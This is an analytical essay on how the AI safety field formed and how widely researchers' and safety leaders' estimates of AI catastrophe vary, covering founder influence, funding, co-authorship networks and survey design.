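Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divides people in the field into four waves. He based the division on intuition and gossip, so it is a well-connected insider's judgement rather than a research finding.

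| Wave | When they joined | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Set up the first institutions and ideas before about 2015 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Shane Legg, Holden Karnofsky |
| Old guard | Joined or supported the founders before about 2015 | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah |
| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | Beth Barnes, Rohin Shah, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | After about 2020 | Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland |

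The founders Ngo identifies did not all agree. In 2008, Hanson, an economist, argued at length against Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion. Karnofsky published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He later changed his mind about much of it and led the foundation that became the field's largest funder.

Ngo used to think that luck explained why the early members of the AI safety field were more right about AI progress than most academics. He now thinks they were good thinkers, and that the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately the people who arrived first. He concludes that reaching a few exceptional people is more useful than recruiting large numbers.

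One commenter replied that about a dozen people who had attended his college between 2017 and 2020 now worked full time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. He took this as a sign of social contagion, because people who had come to the idea separately should have been spread more evenly across the colleges. The comparison is useful because colleges at one university admit broadly similar students, but it is a single anecdote, and he may have noticed his own college because it was unusual. It is also evidence about how people found the field, and people who hear an argument from friends can still check it properly.

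Another commenter pointed to a different kind of selection. People who worried about AI early also seemed to be the ones who took COVID seriously in February 2020. That may reflect skill at responding to unusual news, but the commenter thought it might also reflect a general pessimism, like that of economists who predict more recessions than occur. If so, the early members were right about the pandemic partly because they expected bad things to happen, which is a poor reason to trust them about AI.

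Ngo's own evidence has a similar weakness. He judges the founders partly by how insightful he finds them in conversation, but he learned to think about AI using their concepts. He noted himself that founders may seem brilliant to people inside a paradigm because they handle its ideas better than anyone else. The early members were clearly right that AI would advance much faster than most academics expected, but that progress does not settle whether they were also right about catastrophe.

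### A study from outside the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published the best-known outside study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in 2024. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people interested in these ideas. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, began giving large sums to this community through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed said on the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the researchers started with the fund to find out who was working on AI safety.

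They then examined how the community produces and spreads knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists the four sites they studied:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities reinforce each other. A student might meet the ideas in a campus reading group, get career advice from an organisation that shares them, and then publish on a forum where others quickly build on the work without formal peer review. The prizes could directly affect estimates of risk. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views about AI.

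The recruits had much in common before they arrived. Ahmed said that many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. They also tended to read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Researchers in Price's invisible colleges mostly came to know each other through their work, but these recruits also shared moral ideas. Many of these ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly.

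The study makes a good case that such a community exists, but it did not measure how much anyone's estimate of risk changed at any of the four sites. Ahmed later began interviewing members for another study, which could come closer to measuring this (UC Santa Cruz, 2025). The review process also calls for some caution. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's work. The editors chose this process because other venues had objected to criticism of the AI community. Still, a critical study of a close community would be more convincing if its reviewers had come from outside a sympathetic group.

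*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the criticism by adopting an argument by Timnit Gebru and Torres that the movement's ideas descend partly from eugenics. That history may help explain whose harms the founders noticed first, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the complaint about ideological uniformity but reports that the field has since broadened, for example into AI governance and the safety of whole systems.

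Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at how researchers check one another's work. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, only one person coded it, and Navaie did not code other AI papers for comparison. But if the pattern holds, a mistake shared by the whole community could last a long time.

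Who founded AI safety also depends on what the field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, such as bias and invasions of privacy. By that definition, the researchers who showed that face recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women would also count as founders. A narrower definition makes agreement about catastrophe more likely from the start, because it leaves out many people who study AI's harms but worry about harms other than catastrophe.

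### Courses, fellowships, forums and money

Introductory courses are probably the most direct way for the founders' arguments to reach newcomers. The best-known course, now run by the charity BlueDot Impact, grew out of a reading list that Ngo put together in 2021. Participants read a few texts each week and discuss them in small groups. This can spread good arguments quickly and gives everyone a common vocabulary, but thousands of people may also read the same arguments in the same order and miss the same flaw. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written from inside the community, raises the concern that some participants skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments.

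Recruitment can also fill a field with people who think alike. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes a common argument that a person who brings in "two other people like me" has greatly increased their impact. The post objects that nobody would do any research if everyone only recruited. But people who look for recruits like themselves will also tend to find people who already share their views, and the field could grow for years without its members hearing from anyone else.

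After a course, many people apply for a fellowship. The largest is MATS, which matches early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants, the programme can pick very able people, and mentors can also pick people who think as they do. Hiring has the same problem. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently screened applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

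Forums let researchers respond to each other within hours, whereas even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. The Alignment Forum, a more selective relative of LessWrong, admits people once existing members trust them, usually because of what they have posted on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. This keeps the quality of discussion high by the members' own standards, but a critic who rejects those standards may find it hard to get in. Views of the danger still vary on the forums. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, found that two main ways of framing the risk coexisted.

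Funding is more concentrated than the discussion. The foundation Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Government agencies had shown limited interest in alignment, so researchers whom Coefficient turned down had few other sources of funding. MATS and the technical training programme ARENA both depend on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in an article that criticised the arrangement.

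A funder can influence a field without demanding any particular belief. If it thinks catastrophe is fairly likely, it will fund people whose projects make sense on that assumption, and sceptics will take other jobs. This selection effect would occur even if every grant went to an honest and capable researcher.

Funding may soon grow a lot without becoming much less concentrated. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* anticipates an unprecedented amount of money from share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI staff and from OpenAI's foundation. Ngo has described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural and financial centre of effective altruism. If that is right, people who made their money building advanced AI will pay for much of the research on its dangers. They may have different biases from the earlier donors, but they come from the same network.

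### Who writes papers with whom?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one part of this separation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics here means research on topics such as fairness, accountability and present-day harm. The number of these safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the links between the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them.

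Roytburg and Miller found that about 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

Much of this concentration has nothing to do with the division between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network but randomly reassigned which authors counted as safety or ethics researchers, the top 1 percent still carried 52.9 percent of the chains. When they instead rewired the links at random, keeping each author's number of links the same, the figure was 38.3 percent. So a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in this research, and the division between the two camps adds only about five percentage points to the concentration.

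They also stress that the bridge is fragile, because removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share carried by the top 1 percent to zero. But the same happened in both randomised networks. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled.

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, also mapped collaborations in AI safety and found that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect academia and industry. A few such people could carry ideas both ways between the two.

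Co-authorship shows who works together but very little about what they believe, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it misses other forms of intellectual exchange. Two people can write a paper on making models more robust while one thinks catastrophe is likely and the other thinks the idea is silly. Their keyword method would classify both as safety researchers. A person can also take an estimate from a founder's book without ever working with or meeting the founder. The data start in 2020 and leave out forum posts and preprints, where much of the field's early argument took place. Yudkowsky rarely publishes at these conferences, so he would barely appear in the network, even though his writing led some prominent researchers into the field.

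## How far apart are estimates of AI catastrophe?

Maps of co-authors show who works with whom, but not what they believe. Several organisations have asked them directly. The typical estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe ranges from about 2 percent to 25 percent, depending on the group and the question, and individual estimates range from under 0.01 percent to 99 percent. Founders' influence doesn't explain all of this spread, because some of the people who seem to disagree were answering different questions.

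### What each group said

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. Most respondents divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Each also answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

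The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions. In May and June 2026 it asked about AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

AI safety leaders answered a survey in February 2026, before a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The table also includes the average estimate from users of the forecasting website Metaculus, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports.

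| Group and date | Answers | Event | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 352 in whole survey | Extremely bad outcome, if machines outperform people at everything | 5% | – | – |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 559 | Same | 5% | 14% | 48% gave at least 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,704 | Same | 5% | 9% | 38% gave at least 10% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 149 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | SD 22.1; middle half spans 19 points |
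| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Same | 5% | 16.2% | SD 23; middle half spans 19 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 655 | Same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | SD 22.2; middle half spans 19.9 points |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 162 | Same, because people can't control AI (no time limit) | 10% | 20.5% | SD 26.2; middle half spans 29 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 661 | Same | 10% | 19.4% | SD 26; middle half spans 29 points |
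| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% | SD 24.2; middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | – | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – | – |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | – | Same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – | – |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | – | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | – | 5% | – |

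(SD is the standard deviation, in percentage points.)

On the main 2023 question, the 1,321 researchers gave a mean estimate of 16 percent and a median of 5 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. A writer can therefore make researchers sound worried by quoting the mean, or calm by quoting the median.

Opinions also differ widely within each group. The groups overlap, since the most worried quarter of researchers gave at least 19 percent on that question and the least worried quarter of safety leaders gave 14 percent or less. On the log-odds scale, the middle half of the leaders' answers spans about 1.8 units, which is also the distance between the median leader and the median researcher. Answers varied even more in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle 90 percent of estimates of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

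### Different disasters, deadlines and conditions

Estimates depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought it 62 percent likely that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. For an event that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, they gave a 1 percent chance by 2050 if progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid.

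Because of these different thresholds, estimates can seem to contradict each other when they don't. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave no more than 1 percent by 2030. But the MIT study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, along with civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), so a severe enough cyberattack would qualify even if it killed no one.

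An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is much higher than 5 percent, but "bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that when AI Impacts asked about the two separately in 2016, the medians were 10 percent for "bad" and 5 percent for "extremely bad".

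Most of the surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, though respondents may think one is far more likely than the other. One of the 59 leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought most of the danger came from the after-effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation, which is not what people usually mean by losing control of AI.

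Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Shlegeris could therefore report a p(doom) of about 35 percent if "doom" means takeover, or about 9 percent (a quarter of 35) if it means extinction.

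The leaders' question and the panel's question ask about events that only partly overlap. The leaders' question includes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless, which the panel's question excludes. If a disaster killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, only the panel's question would count it. The leaders' question also included catastrophes that AI didn't cause. In a world of rapid progress, the panel's experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. If the leaders did the same, AI would account for about 17 percentage points of their 25 percent median, though people who work on AI safety probably attribute a larger share to AI.

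A long deadline has little effect on the estimates. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the researchers' median at 5 percent and lowered the mean by only two percentage points. But the panel's estimate for rapid progress was 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, so two people with the same view of the future could give answers ten times apart if one were thinking of 2030 and the other of 2100.

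The panel's estimate for 2100 also depends on how fast AI progresses, rising from 2 percent if progress is slow to 10 percent if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute describes slow progress as a world where AI is only a capable assistant. A critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the slow scenario in an earlier wave was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as able as a person across nearly all work. If the critic is right and the scenario hasn't changed, the 2 percent estimate assumes fairly advanced AI, and people who expect progress to stall might give a lower one.

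### When the wording alone changes the answer

The researchers' answers are inconsistent in a way that differences in definition can't explain. Their median estimate was 5 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment, but 10 percent for the chance that this happens because humans can't control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it's unlikely that the second question happened to go to more worried people. It probably drew higher estimates because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

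The answer format may matter even more. In a separate study, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for extinction risks as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. Grace defends the AI Impacts method in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* and doubts that this result undermines her survey. She knows of only one such result, and she argues that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 percent than 5. Her second point is fair for respondents who already had a tiny number in mind, but some may have had no number in mind until they saw the question.

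### Named estimates

Individuals often choose their own question as well as their own answer, and the events in this table differ accordingly.

| Person | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 99% |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | about 35% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | about 10% |
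| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | at least 10% |
| Yann LeCun | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | below 0.01% |

Yampolskiy's figure comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Nanda's, which he himself called "ridiculously high", comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

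Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known statement of his view is the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is conditional, so someone could accept it completely and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. LeCun's figure also seems to depend on what people choose to build. *The Economics of p(doom)* places it beside a scenario called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". So he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which machines people will build, as well as about how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe.

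Christiano defined his estimates with unusual care. Besides the 22 percent for takeover, he gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Newspapers could have quoted any of these as his p(doom). In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He sounds more worried than in 2023, but we can't tell how much more because he gave no number.

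Definitions also get lost when one writer repeats another's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's one-in-six total for all risks as the probability of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, it was the probability of any existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, including a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that such differences make direct comparison risky. It also marks leaders of companies that build advanced AI, since their position may limit what they can say.

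In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50 percent, but that he usually said 10 to 20 percent to allow for the opinions of people who were less worried. Few people report both their independent impression and their adjusted figure, so readers comparing public estimates can't tell how much of the agreement comes from people moving towards each other's views.

Some people may also soften what they say in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His posts prompted a quick succession of warnings from staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which Zeteo collected in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10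 percent, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware. The beliefs behind the warnings may well be older than the posts that prompted them.

### What remains when the question is the same

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them all for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, said 20 percent. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, said 0.12 percent. The odds implied by these estimates differ by a factor of about 200. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the result shows how large a disagreement can be even when people answer the same question, but it is little evidence of how common such disagreement is.

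The gap between researchers and safety leaders is smaller. The two groups answered fairly similar questions, and the researchers' median was 5 percent while the leaders' was 25 percent, a difference of about a factor of six in odds. Some of this must come from the leaders being free to count other causes, and some from AI improving a great deal in the two and a half years between the surveys, but these are unlikely to explain all of it. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median near 50 percent on almost the same question before hearing the speakers, so people who choose to attend an event on a topic can be even more worried than those who lead the field.

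AI researchers' views may also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, or people who expect explosive growth may be keener to work where they think it will happen.

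### Who answered the researchers' survey?

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI. He read the questions and declined. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

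His point about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three about extinction, which mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the mean was 9 percent with it and between 14 and 19 percent on the questions without it. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, because researchers rated a narrower disaster as more likely than a broader one. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. But the question that came closest to naming a mechanism got the highest estimates, so more detail might not have lowered them.

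Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the email, as she had.

Grace responds mainly to the suspicion that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. About 15 percent of those invited did so. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts paid participants $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including those of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes, and saw no clear difference in response rates. She admits this was not a careful experiment.

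She accepts that AI safety researchers probably responded more often than others, but only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent.

This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the median. It also makes it less likely that the founders influenced respondents directly, since people who had discussed the subject a few times at most can't have absorbed much of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But it also supports Dietterich's complaint, which Grace may not have intended. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as people who have, scientists may simply say 5 percent when something seems unlikely but not absurd.

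Sceptics like Dietterich could still have lowered the median if they had taken part. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined why they did so, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned objections to this kind of research. Suppose a tenth of all non-respondents were sceptics who stayed away for such reasons, and the rest resembled the respondents. These sceptics would be about 8.5 percent of everyone invited, and the median for the whole group would be roughly the respondents' 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent. The median would fall to the respondents' lower quartile only if about two in five non-respondents were such sceptics, which is possible but not suggested by any of the evidence.

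Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answered that funding for this work had been easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please any funder. Funders can still influence which questions get asked year after year, even if they don't affect the answers.

### An open question gives a different picture

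For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London asked researchers to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than to estimate probabilities (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). The team collected 3,718 answers in June and July 2024 and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

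O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts who can predict the future, which hides the researchers' uncertainty and leaves them no room to describe the risks in their own way.

The two surveys contradict each other much less than the headlines suggest, because the 3 percent is a share of respondents and the 5 percent is the median respondent's probability estimate. Someone can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. AI Impacts' respondents answered in a similar way in 2023, when 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed.

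"Alignment and control" was a separate category from existential risk and accounted for another 4.0 percent. Adding disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears could bring the total to 12 percent, though many of those answers had nothing to do with extinction. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". Five percent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of other researchers.

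Still, the open question can help show how seriously researchers take the probabilities they give. Half of the researchers in 2023 gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5 percent chance. If they believed that as they believe a weather forecast, one would expect far more than 3 percent to call it their greatest worry. They may worry more about what they can see or influence, as most people do, or many may not hold the 5 percent estimate very firmly.

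The London sample also has weaknesses. The team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The final data include 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Grace uses the 4 percent figure when she compares the two surveys. The team didn't pay participants and offered the survey only in English, and it is hard to say which way these choices would bias the answers about extinction.

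Other experts' concerns are similarly scattered. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT panel chose their top three worries from a list of 24, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent.

### Did the leaders' survey poll one circle of friends?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the survey of 59 leaders soon after its publication. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of AI safety leaders. He thought the invitees represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on the subject.

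An organiser replied that the selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but agreed that the effect Kulveit described was real. The organisers had recommended certain memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though the organiser didn't have complete data.

Kulveit's complaint about the memos mainly concerned priorities. Several widely read memos argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 73 percent of respondents then wanted more resources for that work. The memos are much less likely to have produced the median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or disempowerment, since most attendees must have had a view on that for years. Selection is the simpler explanation for that figure, because according to the published results, the sample probably leans towards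 people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention.

It is less clear whether the missing leaders would have raised or lowered the median. Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle Kulveit described, including the one around Yudkowsky's institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee judged that roughly two and a half of the five were decently represented. More people from the first two groups would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it.

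Even within this selected group, estimates range from 5 to 95 percent. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so beliefs about when AGI will arrive account for about 6 percent of the variation. If these leaders got a common estimate from the founders, most have since moved far from it.

### Why did the researchers' median stay at 5 percent?

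Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as AI systems went from beating people at Go to writing essays and computer code. The year by which they gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

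The median is stable partly because people tend to round their answers to 1, 5 or 10 percent. Opinion can therefore shift a good deal before the median changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, but the median didn't move. The mean on the extinction question rose slightly, so there was no clear trend. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the earlier and later respondents differed somewhat.

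A steady estimate can also be reasonable. Most of these questions had no deadline, and the earlier arrival of powerful AI by itself adds danger only by leaving less time to prepare. Hinton and Bengio were alarmed by the same progress, but a researcher who had always expected powerful AI to arrive eventually had less reason to change their estimate. Alternatively, the researchers may have been repeating a conventional small number that was never closely based on evidence, so new evidence would not change it.

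The flat median is evidence against the idea that the founders' alarm spread steadily through AI research. In those seven years, *Superintelligence* became widely known, AI safety became a profession, and Hinton left Google to warn the public, though only months before the 2023 survey. If researchers had been adopting the belief from the founders or from famous colleagues, the median should have risen. The founders could have had most of their effect before 2016, but *Superintelligence* was then only two years old.

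All this applies only up to 2023. In that year, about 35 percent of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The samples and questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Researchers might also want to slow down because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, without having raised their estimates of the chance of extinction.

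## Are people persuaded by the arguments, or did they arrive convinced?

AI safety leaders estimate a much higher chance of catastrophe than AI researchers in general do. They may know arguments that most researchers have never studied. Or they may have gone into AI safety because they were already worried, in which case their high estimates mostly reflect who chose to enter the field.

Selection can also affect the arguments themselves. If people have worked full time on one side of a debate for twenty years, a newcomer will find that side better prepared, whether or not it is right. This could mislead even someone who arrives with no opinion, defers to nobody and checks every argument carefully.

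### Who works on the case against?

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why estimates such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070 seemed too high to him. One reason was that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time arguing that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguing that it isn't.

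Readers can weigh every argument they see correctly and still be misled if most of the case against has not been written down. Suppose there are ten independent arguments on each side, each worth 0.5 in log-odds, so that someone who started at even odds and knew all twenty would stay there. If the worried side has found eight of its arguments and the other side has found two, a reader who starts at even odds and correctly adds up these ten reaches +3 in log-odds, or about 95 percent.

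Sempere quoted a discussion among members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, who compared the debate to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. More people defend Christianity for a living than attack it, so apologists have answers ready for the common objections, while most of their opponents have never heard the apologists' best points. Even a fair-minded person who happened to end up among the apologists would think they were winning.

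The same thing can happen with AI risk. Someone who hears the case and puts the chance at one in a million probably won't spend years as a dissident in the field. The forecasters had in mind neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy experts who lose interest early. These people's objections might be weak and easy to answer when they leave, but years of work might have made the objections much stronger.

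The forecasters added that defenders of evolution have compiled similar collections of replies to creationists, and evolution is true. The side with more arguments available may therefore still be right, but winning most of the debates is weaker evidence for its view than it feels.

A commenter replied to Sempere that this matters less for a topic as old as AI risk, because the thousandth argument is less likely to change the overall conclusion than the tenth, even if most new work still goes into reasons to worry. In the example above, if the worried side had found all ten of its arguments and the other side eight, the reader would reach 73 percent instead of 95. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the case against worrying is still undiscovered.

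*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* notes that critics have made their case mainly in the popular media and that academics have rarely examined it rigorously. The paper reconstructs three of the critics' arguments. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That argument is about priorities, so it could be correct without making extinction any less likely.

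*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* presents the reasons an interviewer collected from effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction, or who thought their movement overrated AI safety. The interviewer wanted to understand these people rather than convince them. Interviews like this can preserve objections that would otherwise disappear, but they can't produce objections that would take years to develop.

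Sempere also distrusted the concepts behind the arguments. Many date from the 2000s, when people imagined AI systems unlike today's neural networks, and it isn't clear which of the old worries still apply. The same commenter thought that neural networks had increased the danger, because they are hard to understand and control.

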